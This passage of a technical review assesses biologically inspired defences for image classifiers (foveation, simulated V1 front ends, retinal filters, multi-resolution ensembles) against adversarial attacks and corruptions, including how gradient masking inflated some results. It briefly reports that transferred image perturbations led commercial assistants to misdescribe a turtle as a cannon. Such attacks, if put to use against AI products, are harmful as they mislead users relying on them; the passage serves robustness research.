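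The warping result from Reddy and colleagues is better evidence for foveation itself than the R-Blur results, because warping, unlike R-Blur, adds no noise. But the effect was small in later tests by Shah and colleagues, where warping scored 2.2 percent under attack. Reddy's team ran most of their tests on ten visually distinct categories with five-step attacks, whereas Shah's team used 1,000 categories and 25 steps.

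Warping did not help with corruptions either. It scored 32.5 percent, about a point below the plain network. One likely reason is that the method skips pixels instead of averaging them, so the noise in the remaining pixels stays at full strength.

### Scrambled texture in peripheral vision

Texture models offer a different account of what peripheral vision contributes. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, asked whether adversarially trained networks discard the same information as the edge of human vision. They started with random noise and adjusted it until a network responded to it almost as it did to a real photograph. In symbols, they looked for

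x̃ = argmin over x₀ of ‖ g(x) − g(x₀) ‖₂,

where x is the photograph, x₀ the adjusted image and g the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. Whatever differs between x and x̃ is information that the layer mostly ignores.

The images made with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept the rough structure of the object but had locally scrambled texture, while those made with an ordinary ResNet-50 looked nothing like the photograph. Harrington and Deza made a third set with a texture model of peripheral vision.

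Twelve people then tried to tell the images apart while looking at the centre of a screen. In one task they saw three images for a tenth of a second each and picked the odd one out. They could easily distinguish the ordinary network's images from the originals at every distance from the point of gaze. For the adversarially trained network's images, their performance declined with distance and was close to chance beyond about 30 degrees. Their performance on the texture model's images declined similarly.

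Harrington and Deza conjecture that peripheral vision acts as a "natural visual regularizer", a constraint that keeps the visual system from learning fragile features. But the two curves match closely partly because the researchers had tuned the texture model so that its distortions were about as strong as those in the adversarially trained network's images. They also did not train any network on foveated pictures, so the experiment does not show that peripheral processing causes robustness.

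Gant, Banburski and Deza (2021), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of a Foveated Texture Transform Module*, had already tested the causal claim more directly. They built a foveated texture transformation into VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, to scramble its inner features instead of the pixels. They trained it from ten random starts on 20 categories of scenes and 20 categories of objects. The transformation made scene recognition significantly more robust to PGD attacks, but the change for objects was not statistically significant. Scrambled texture may suit scenes better because a forest or a beach is recognisable from its textures alone, while recognising an object depends more on how its parts fit together.

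In an early version of the R-Blur paper, Shah and Raj (2023) point out that R-Blur resisted stronger attacks than the scrambled-texture method did. The two teams used different networks and data, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether blur or scrambled texture works better.

Texture models may also help with different corruptions than R-Blur does. Pramod and Deza describe a 2024 study in which Harrington and colleagues trained networks on pictures with scrambled peripheral texture. The training helped the networks detect objects but not classify them, and they tolerated geometric distortions better than noise-like ones. R-Blur did especially well on noise. This contrast makes sense if a network learns to do without the information that its training removes.

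Deza worked on both the 2021 and 2022 texture studies, but his review with Pramod still lists the idea that foveation acts as a regulariser as an open hypothesis. Competing explanations for foveation include saving neural resources and guiding action, and neither requires foveation to make vision more robust.

Some researchers now build foveation into the network instead of the training pictures. Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues (2026) describe such a transformer in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers*. It combines information at several scales and processes only the parts of a picture that it selects. On 100 ImageNet categories, it scored 57.8 percent on corrupted pictures, compared with 56.0 percent for a standard transformer, but it did worse on severe defocus blur, with 20.9 percent against 25.9. When the network processed every part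 of the picture, its accuracy on corrupted pictures rose to 62.9 percent, so processing only selected parts does not explain the gain. The design uses the same set of scales at every location, with no loss of detail away from a point of gaze.

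## Placing a simulated primary visual cortex before the network

Whereas R-Blur imitates the eye, VOneNet, a family of networks from 2020, replaces the first layers of an ordinary image network with a fixed, noisy model of V1. Every picture passes through this model in both training and testing, so the rest of the network learns only from V1-like input. The model transforms the training images, as blurring or greying does, but it produces 512 maps of simulated neural responses instead of another picture.

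### Does similarity to V1 predict robustness?

Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) based the idea on a correlation they report in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They measured how well the activations of 30 ImageNet networks predicted the responses of 102 macaque V1 neurons to pictures of textures and noise, then attacked each network with PGD within very small bounds. The networks that predicted the V1 responses better also kept more accuracy under attack. The correlation was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three networks that had been adversarially trained.

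Robustness may cause a network's similarity to V1, rather than the reverse. Adversarial training itself makes a network more like V1, a result that *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reproduces.

The correlation also depends on the benchmark. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 models on a large collection of brain and behaviour benchmarks. Average similarity to neural recordings explained at most 13 percent of the variation in the models' robustness to attacks. The benchmark built on the same V1 recordings that Dapello's team used predicted robustness much better, so the original finding probably holds for those recordings but not for brain similarity in general.

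### From pixels to noisy responses

The front end begins with Gabor filters, a standard mathematical description of what a V1 neuron responds to. Each one is a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges:

g(x, y) = exp( −x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂² ) × cos(2πf x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel's coordinates after rotation to the filter's orientation, f is the number of stripes per unit of distance, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the patch. Dapello and colleagues drew the orientations, stripe widths and sizes at random from distributions that physiologists recorded in primates and kept them fixed, whereas an ordinary network learns its first filters from the training pictures.

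Half of the 512 filters feed simulated simple cells, which pass on positive responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half feed complex cells. A complex cell combines two copies of a filter, one with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to the other, so it responds to a stripe of the right orientation and width almost regardless of its exact position.

The last step adds noise. The model rescales the responses so that their average matches that of real V1 neurons, 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, and then turns each response r into

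r + √r × z,

where z is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution. The variance of the noise equals the response, roughly as in real neurons. At the average response, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, nearly twice the signal. Strong responses are noisier in absolute terms but more reliable, because the ratio of signal to noise is √r. A trained layer then compresses the 512 maps to the number that the rest of the network expects.

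### Large gains against attacks, small ones on corruptions

The table gives percentages of correct answers for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The attacked column is the average accuracy under six white-box PGD attacks, two for each of three ways of measuring a perturbation's size. The L-infinity bounds were 1/1020 and 1/255.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
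| With the simulated V1 | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| Adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| ANT with Stylized-ImageNet | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

Dapello and colleagues emphasise an 18-point improvement over the ordinary network, but this is the average of a 34.7-point gain under attack and a 1.2-point gain on corruptions. Training on damaging noise and repainted pictures (the last row) gained 13.8 points on corruptions and lost less accuracy on clean images, but it gave almost no protection against attacks.

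An independent retest found even less benefit on corruptions. Machiraju, Choung and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition*, measured an average accuracy of 38.2 percent with the simulated V1 and 38.1 percent without it. These averages combine large gains and losses on individual corruptions. Accuracy rose by 13 points on pixelation and 7 on glass blur, but fell by 13 on fog, 8 on reduced contrast and 5 on snow.

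The noise may explain part of the loss on fog. Fog and low contrast weaken the filters' responses, which lowers their signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is √r for a response of strength r, so it halves when the response falls to a quarter of its strength. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Similarity to V1 again brought a narrow benefit when Machiraju's team retested a network that other researchers had trained on small pictures to imitate recordings from mouse V1. The network did far better than its baseline on noise but worse on ten of the 15 corruptions, and its average was 70.6 percent, compared with 72.3 percent for the baseline.

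### What the noise and the cells contribute

Dapello and colleagues removed or altered one component at a time and retrained the network. The figures are changes in percentage points relative to the full model.

| Change | Clean | Corrupted | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | +2.6 | +1.5 | −30.6 |
| No simple cells | −2.1 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| No complex cells | +0.8 | +0.6 | −4.5 |
| No fine-striped filters | −4.7 | +1.9 | −3.8 |
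| No broad-striped filters | +0.1 | −0.7 | −1.6 |
| Filter settings drawn uniformly | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

The protection against attacks comes mainly from the noise. The noise slightly reduces robustness to corruptions, for which the simple cells matter most. The version without noise predicted the V1 recordings about as well as the full model but was much less resistant to attacks, so similarity to V1, at least as the team measured it, cannot explain the difference in resistance.

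However, when the team added the same kind of noise after the first layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, its average gain across attacks and corruptions was less than half that of the network with the full front end. The V1 filters and the noise therefore reinforce each other.

The team also trained a network with noise, then switched the noise off for the attack and the test. More than half of the gain under attack remained. Since a network without noise gives the attacker exact gradients, most of the benefit must come from what the later layers learned from noisy input.

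### Biological filters against arbitrary ones

In the table above, drawing the filter settings uniformly from the same range, rather than according to how common each is in V1, made little difference. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) tested this more cleanly in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They removed the noise from the front end, so that only the filters differed, and trained four ResNet-18 networks of each kind on Tiny ImageNet.

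The networks with biological settings did better on all 15 corruptions, averaging 23.9 percent accuracy, compared with 21.8 percent for uniform settings and 22.1 percent for ordinary networks. On clean pictures, accuracy was 56.6, 55.7 and 57.7 percent, respectively. Biological Gabor filters thus gave a modest benefit on corruptions that arbitrary ones did not.

This evidence doesn't fully support the word "necessary" in the paper's title. Uniform sampling set each filter's size independently of its stripe width, which produced many very small filters with very fine stripes. These filters are rare in V1 and responded more strongly than any others. Leaving them out might be enough to recover the benefit, without matching the rest of the biological distribution. Sampling uniformly from only the combinations of size and stripe width found in V1 would test this.

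### Adding the retina and the thalamus

Before a signal reaches V1, it passes through the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay station in the thalamus. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, built a fixed model of both. It first subtracts the average brightness around each pixel and divides the result by that average. It then applies filters that compare a small centre with its surroundings:

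w(d) = exp(−d²/r_c²) − k × exp(−d²/r_s²),

where d is the distance from the centre, r_c and r_s are the radii of centre and surround, and k is the relative strength of the surround. Three of the four channels compare colours, such as red in the centre with green around it. The fourth has no colour and also divides its responses by the local contrast.

The reported improvements are relative, meaning that the gain in accuracy on corrupted pictures is expressed as a share of the ordinary network's accuracy:

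relative gain = (A_new − A_ordinary) / A_ordinary

By this measure, the pre-cortical stage improved a ResNet-18 by 12.3 percent, and adding the simulated V1 raised the improvement to 18.5 percent. (These figures are from the abstract; the main text gives 12.7 and 18.1.) The gains are smaller in percentage points because all the networks misclassified roughly three quarters of the corrupted pictures.

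| Front end | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 22.0 |
| V1 only | 57.4 | 24.3 |
| Pre-cortical only | 57.6 | 24.7 |
| Pre-cortical and V1 | 55.7 | 26.0 |

The pre-cortical stage alone raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.7 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points. With both stages, accuracy rose by 3.9 points on corrupted images and fell by 2.3 points on clean ones. Piper's team trained the networks on the 64-pixel images of Tiny ImageNet, without simulated neural noise, and did not test them with adversarial attacks.

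A year later, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) described a larger version in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They tuned the pre-cortical model to six properties of recorded LGN cells, added noise at both stages, and trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. Each figure is an average over three random starts.

| Front end | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All corruptions |
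|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 29.2 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 49.5 | 38.8 |
| V1 only | 72.9 | 35.9 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 52.2 | 40.4 |
| Pre-cortical and V1 | 70.4 | 39.6 | 37.5 | 30.6 | 53.5 | 41.9 |

(The overall averages are as published, though they are one to one and a half points higher than the category figures imply.)

The full front end now lowered clean accuracy by 5 points and raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 3.1. Augmentation worked much better. PRIME, a method that applies random combinations of image transformations, raised the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted pictures to 52.6 percent without lowering its clean accuracy. Adding both biological stages to PRIME raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by only another 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4, although it increased accuracy under attack from 14.3 to 30.7 percent.

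Piper's team also removed components here, and the results fit poorly with the theory behind VOneNet. Without the simulated V1, accuracy rose slightly on clean pictures and on corrupted ones (from 41.9 to 42.7 percent), and fell only from 53.8 to 51.8 percent under the weaker attacks. Removing either the contrast normalisation or the colourless pathway made the simulated V1 responses much less like real ones but did not change robustness.

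The position of the noise affected accuracy under attack, which fell to 48.5 percent when the team removed the pre-cortical noise and strengthened the V1 noise to compensate.

### In what sense the corruptions were new

None of these networks was trained on corrupted images, so strictly speaking all 15 corruptions were unseen. But the front end alters the input that the later layers learn from, and some of its effects resemble the test corruptions.

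Training with the simulated noise exposes the network to random variation, although in the simulated cortex's responses instead of in pixels. Shot noise is the most similar image distortion, since its variance also grows with the signal.

The filters also remove fine detail. VOneNet treats a 224-pixel picture as 8 degrees wide, which gives 28 pixels per degree. Its finest filters respond most strongly to striped patterns with 5.6 cycles per degree, or one cycle every 5 pixels, so the front end responds weakly to much finer detail. Pixel noise, pixelation and JPEG compression mostly alter detail at that finer scale. They therefore belong with blur among the similar distortions, while weather and reduced contrast are dissimilar.

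Sorted this way, the ImageNet results show little transfer. Both versions of the front end gained on noise and digital effects and lost on weather. In the small noise-free networks, however, adding both stages raised accuracy from 23.7 to 30.1 percent on snow and from 20.7 to 25.3 percent on fog. The difference might come from the noise, as expected from the √r argument, but the picture size and the network also changed.

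In the one direct comparison, R-Blur scored higher on corrupted pictures. Like R-Blur, the simulated cortex stays on during testing, so the filter itself may account for part of any gain. A model of early vision used only during training would avoid this ambiguity. Bansal and Kancharla do this in *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness* by using a model of the LGN as a penalty in the loss.

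### How strong the attacks were

A network with random noise gives a slightly different gradient each time, which can send an attack in the wrong direction. To adjust for this, Dapello and colleagues wrote the noise as a separate random input, as in the formula above, so that the gradient could pass through the front end to the pixels. They also averaged ten gradients at every step of the attack, each computed with fresh noise. They confirmed that more steps did more damage and that large enough perturbations reduced accuracy to zero.

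These precautions are sensible, but they cannot rule out a better attack. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that passed the usual checks but was still weak. Hoak's team left out seven VOneNet models because AutoAttack could not be run on them, and took this as a sign that earlier tests had overestimated the models' robustness.

That inference is doubtful. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, had to adapt it for randomised networks by averaging 20 gradients and dropping one of its four attacks. Even with suitable gradient averaging, AutoAttack can be too weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), it did much less damage to randomised defences than an attack designed for them.

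Later tests suggest that the simulated V1 has a real but limited benefit. Piper's team used 64 attack steps and found that averaging 64 gradients instead of ten lowered accuracy only marginally. At an L-infinity bound of 1/255, the network with the simulated V1 classified 30.4 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 0.4 percent for the ordinary network. At 4/255, the usual bound for ImageNet, accuracy was 1.2 percent with the simulated V1 and 3.0 percent with the full front end. Machiraju and colleagues used a stronger version of PGD and also found a benefit only against small perturbations.

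### Retinal gap junctions

An April 2026 paper reports far higher figures for a model of the retina alone. Gap junctions are channels that let electric current flow directly between neighbouring cells. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, simulated a grid of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel, in which the voltage V_i of each cell follows

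c × dV_i/dt = −g_L (V_i − E) + Σ_j g (V_j − V_i) + I_i.

The first term on the right pulls the cell back to its resting voltage E, the second lets current flow in from each neighbour j, and I_i is the input from the pixel. Because current flows from higher to lower voltage, the grid smooths out differences between neighbours. The filter runs for 300 simulated milliseconds and passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary network.

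On greyscale CIFAR-10 images, three networks with this filter scored between 44 and 68 percent under a PGD attack with a bound of 0.03, close to the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Networks defended with JPEG compression instead scored about 10 percent. Adding salt-and-pepper noise to the training images raised the filtered networks' scores to between 69 and 85 percent.

After training with noise, the filtered ResNet-50 scored 83 percent under the 30-step attack but only 76 percent under a single-step attack with half the bound. This is a warning sign, because the more powerful attack should have lowered the score more.

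The reason it did not is that Yue and colleagues computed the perturbations without taking the filter into account, and only then passed the attacked pictures through it. When they later rewrote the filter as a 600-step network that gradients could pass through, attacks computed through this version succeeded and the advantage disappeared. They suggest that the filter masks the gradient an attacker needs. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) gives the same explanation for another front end.

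Yue and colleagues defend the original set-up by arguing that the cortex sends no feedback to the retina, so the brain does not adjust its retina by backpropagation either. But an attacker who knows the filter can still compute a gradient through it, so the high scores measure resistance to an attacker unaware of the filter. The paper reports no tests on blur, fog or other common corruptions, where smoothing might have a more genuine effect.

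## Showing the network several noisy resolutions at once

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a network that receives several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions and combines the predictions of many of its layers. Without adversarial training, it seemed to withstand attacks of the usual size, 8/255, about as well as the best adversarially trained networks. Most of that robustness disappeared the same year, when other researchers adapted their attack to the method. The retinal filter of Yue and colleagues similarly looked strong until they computed attacks through it.

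### The argument from eye movements

People classify an object from a series of different images, because their eyes constantly make microsaccades. These are involuntary jitters of roughly 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The centre of the eye can resolve about 1 arcminute, so even the smallest jitter moves the image by more than the finest visible detail. Larger movements, called saccades, also change how blurred and how colourful an object appears.

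Microsaccades are usually thought to keep the image from fading by refreshing the light-sensitive cells. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust. Ordinary training, by contrast, ties each label to a single sharp frame. As possible support, they cite a finding by Elsayed and colleagues that adversarial perturbations partly fool people who see a picture very briefly. But a brief glimpse also leaves the brain less time to process the picture, so this finding does not show that eye movements make the difference.

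### From one picture to twelve channels

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. During both training and testing, the software makes four copies of each picture at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarges the smaller ones back to 32. It adds random noise before and after enlarging, shifts each copy by up to 3 pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. Each copy has three colour channels, and the network processes all twelve channels together, whereas the eye receives its views one after another.

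The coarse copies make an attacker's task harder. Each pixel of the 4-pixel-wide copy averages a block of about 64 original pixels. If an attacker moves those 64 values up or down by eight steps at random, their average typically moves by only 8/√64, or one step. To move the average by the full eight steps, the attacker has to shift all 64 values in the same direction. Fooling every copy therefore seems to require broad, consistent changes, which people are more likely to notice.

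The noise is also large compared with the attack. The paper gives the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a 255-step scale, that is about 25 or 51 steps, compared with eight for the attack.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan mostly started from a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it for a few more epochs on the new pictures. The network became robust only if the learning rate was low, though higher rates could still give good accuracy on clean images. Robustness peaked early in this training and then declined.

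### Combining predictions from many layers

The method's second part relies on the inner layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear readout on each layer of a ResNet-152, then attacked the network's final output. When the attack made the network label a dog as a car, for example, the readouts from most earlier layers still labelled it a dog. Attacks on early layers did not make the readouts from late layers misclassify the image either.

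To use this, they combined the readouts with a rule called CrossMax. Let z(n, c) be the score that readout n gives to category c. The rule has three steps:

1. a(n, c) = z(n, c) − max over c of z(n, c)
2. b(n, c) = a(n, c) − max over n of a(n, c)
3. final score of c = the third-highest b(n, c) over all readouts n

The first step keeps a readout with large scores from dominating, and the second does the same for categories. The Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, inspired the third step. When the predictions come from equally good networks instead of layers, the third step uses the median.

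An invented example with three readouts and the median shows how this works. An attacker has pushed layer C towards "car".

| | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 3 |
| Layer B | 4 | 1 |
| Layer C | 0 | 20 |
| Ordinary average | 3 | 8 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 |

Averaging gives "car" because of one extreme score. After the first step of CrossMax, the dog scores are 0, 0 and −20, and the car scores are −2, −3 and 0. The second step changes nothing here, and "dog" has the higher median, 0 compared with −2 for "car".

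### The reported robustness

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the networks using AutoAttack's setting for randomised networks, which ran two kinds of attack in turn, both with an L-infinity bound of 8/255. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several resolutions only | 89.2 | 41.4 | 65.7 | 25.0 |
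| With CrossMax over layers | 87.1 | 53.1 | 65.7 | 46.3 |
| Three such networks combined | 90.2 | 71.9 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Three networks with light adversarial training | 87.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 51.3 |
| Best adversarially trained rival | – | 73.7 | – | 42.7 |

These results would have been remarkable if correct. The simulated V1 of Dapello and colleagues gave almost no protection at half this bound, although it was tested on the harder ImageNet pictures.

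The CIFAR-10 tests used only 128 pictures, so each result for the new method has a standard error of about 4 points. The lead of 78.1 over 73.7 percent could be due to chance.

A discrepancy in the AutoAttack results deserved more attention. AutoAttack records the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly after each attack. For the three combined networks on CIFAR-100, that share was only 37.3 percent after the second attack, but the headline figure is 48.2 percent. The final figure could not be higher than the running one if the network always gave the same output for the same picture. AutoAttack probably ran the network again on the perturbed pictures at the end, with fresh noise, and some perturbations that had worked once no longer did. It saves perturbations that work under one draw of the noise, whereas a serious attacker would look for ones that work under most draws.

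### Perturbations that people could read

The paper also presented visual evidence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took CIFAR-100 pictures and followed the network's gradient towards a different category for 400 steps, allowing changes of up to 128/255. A pear became two apples when the attack added an edge down the middle, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. Starting from a plain grey square, the procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target categories. It produced noise-like patterns with an ordinary ResNet-152, and shapes that only hinted at the object with an adversarially trained network.

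"Ensemble Everything Everywhere" proposes an "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis" that a network will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The idea is appealing because a perturbation that really turns an image of a pear into an image of an apple should change the network's answer.

But robustness depends on how the network responds to every perturbation within the bound, and following the gradient produces only one of them. A network can have a readable direction that raises the loss and many unreadable ones that raise it faster.

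The same paper contains a counterexample. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked seven ordinary pretrained classifiers with no defence at all. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 to 224 pixels,

P = Σ_r enlarge(P_r),

and added jitter and noise during the search. These attacks, too, produced pictures that people could recognise. Readable perturbations can therefore come from how the attacker searches, even when the networks are fragile.

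The multi-resolution network has much of this search built in. By the chain rule, the gradient at the original picture is the sum of the gradients that pass back through the four copies, and the coarse copies contribute broad, smooth patches. One would therefore expect attacks on the network to be readable whether or not it is robust.

### An attack adapted to the defence

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, retested the method with attacks designed for it. In their corrected results of February 2025, under the same bound of 8/255, these attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.8 and 47.9 percent under the standard attack. The 61.8 percent is lower than the published 72 percent, probably because Zhang's team tested a smaller demonstration version that Fort had made public.

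The explanation is gradient masking. A gradient attack works only if the gradient points towards a perturbation that fools the network. A defence can remove such perturbations, which is real robustness, or it can leave them in place and make the gradient useless for finding them. The measured accuracy looks the same in both cases, because an attack can only set an upper limit:

true worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any particular attack.

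Two parts of this method make the gradient less useful to an attacker. One is the randomness, as with the simulated V1. Suppose the random part of the gradient is ten times as large as the steady part that the attacker needs. Averaging 20 gradients divides the random part by √20, or about 4.5, which still leaves it more than twice as large as the steady part.

The other is CrossMax. In the example above, the final car score comes from layer A alone, so its gradient contains no information about how to change layer B. If the attacker raises layer A's score far enough, a different layer supplies the median and the gradient changes suddenly. The dog score is even less useful to the attacker because its gradient is zero. Layers A and B both rank "dog" first, so the first step sets their dog scores to exactly 0, and a small change to the picture leaves them there. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended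 the switching between layers to frustrate attackers, and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. It did frustrate the standard attack, but a better attack could still find the network's weaknesses.

An attacker can average over more random draws, and can also replace an awkward combining rule with a smoother one when computing the gradient. The attacker then tests the resulting perturbation on the unaltered defence.

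Researchers can also test the attack before they trust its result. In one unit test, they alter the network so that a successful perturbation exists within the bound, then run the attack. A reliable attack should find one almost every time. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard attack passed only 60 percent of the time, so its failures were weak evidence that the defence worked. They also plotted the loss around individual pictures to check whether an attacker could use the gradient to find a perturbation.

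Fort and Lakshminarayanan had checked for masking themselves by replacing the last step of CrossMax with an ordinary average in a CIFAR-100 network with light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack fell from 57.8 to 39.1 percent. They argued that masking was unlikely, since accuracy should have fallen further if masking explained the robustness. But the altered network kept the random copies and the two subtraction steps, and they tested it with the same kind of attack, so the check could easily miss masking.

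Earlier research also gave reason for caution, as Philippon and Gagné (2023) had noted in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most defences built from ensembles, or combinations of networks, remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks. However, *Keep It Real* (2025) describes adaptive attacks on defences that compress a picture and reconstruct it before classification, and some of these defences were hard to break. The paper rules out gradient masking as the reason, which makes the result much stronger evidence of robustness than a high score on a standard suite.

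### The error in the critics' first version

The first version of the critique, from November 2024, reported that the new attack reduced accuracy almost to zero. Fort tried to reproduce this result but could not. He then examined the critics' code and found that it allowed perturbations far above the bound.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains the mistake. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. Each round limited its change to 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's picture instead of the original, so the changes could add up. In Fort's replication, the total change reached 15.8/255 after two rounds, 23.6/255 after three and about 30.5/255 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, enough to hide the original picture under noise. Comparing the final picture with the original would have revealed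 the error.

Jie Zhang confirmed the error by email on 10 December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior researcher on the critique, acknowledged it publicly two days later. The corrected paper credits Fort with finding it.

The correction raised the defence's accuracy from almost zero to 10.9 and 13.6 percent. The method is therefore somewhat more robust than an ordinary network, but far less robust than originally reported or than the best adversarially trained networks, which reach 73.7 and 42.7 percent.

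Fort ran his own properly bounded attack on a stronger version of the network, which combined all 54 layers of a ResNet-152, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed above 20 percent. He called this figure preliminary, and no full evaluation of that version seems to have followed. Even if the figure is confirmed, it is less than half of the original 48 percent.

Fort also argued that some of the successful attacks should not count as failures of the network. At a lecture in Lausanne, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of categories. The audience took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the network had. Small changes to a 32-pixel picture can alter what people see, so the usual assumption that changes of up to 8/255 never do may be wrong.

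Two selected pictures are not enough to defend the original result, though. The attack would have to change what people see in about a third of all test pictures to account for the gap between 13.6 and 47.9 percent, and Fort did not measure how often this happens. Any allowance for such pictures would also have to apply to adversarially trained networks, which are tested under the same bound.

### Other uses and ordinary distortions

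Zhang and colleagues accept that the method may be useful for purposes other than resisting worst-case attacks. One clear example could be image generation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the sum over resolutions with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, to turn a painting of Isaac Newton into recognisable portraits of Albert Einstein and Nikola Tesla. The same technique produced attacks that transferred to commercial systems of the time. At an attack strength of 30/255, GPT-4, Bing Copilot and Claude 3 Opus described a picture of a sea turtle as a cannon, while Gemini Advanced still described a turtle.

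The method might also help a network tolerate noise, blur or fog. But neither the original paper nor Fort's reply reports accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C benchmark, and the critique is about attacks. This network would already have seen Gaussian noise and changed contrast in training. Blur and pixelation would also be similar to its training inputs, because the coarse copies lack fine detail. The informative tests would therefore be snow, frost and fog.

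The closest available test is in a master's thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples* (2025), in which Jabary covered CIFAR-10 pictures with semi-transparent patterns of coloured triangles, like those in some CAPTCHAs. He could still identify every object at half opacity. Networks with extra training that combined the random noise, shuffled resolutions and a little adversarial training kept more than 50 percent accuracy at that opacity. Once the patterns became moderately opaque, these networks did clearly better than multi-resolution networks without the extra training.

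Jabary also trained an ordinary ResNet directly on the patterns. It reached nearly 80 percent, more than the multi-resolution network, but only on the patterns it had seen. The multi-resolution network tolerated all the patterns he tried. This is modest evidence, from one small dataset, that its robustness transfers to a dissimilar distortion. It is unclear how much of the effect comes from imitating eye movements, because Jabary's main tests always combined the noise, the shuffling and the adversarial training.

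He had hoped that the design would give robustness without adversarial training, but without that training accuracy fell close to zero under PGD. He also found that attacks on the whole ensemble were generally ineffective, while attacks on individual layers could do great damage. An attack on the ensemble should normally do more harm, so this may be another sign of gradient masking, although he does not investigate this in the thesis.
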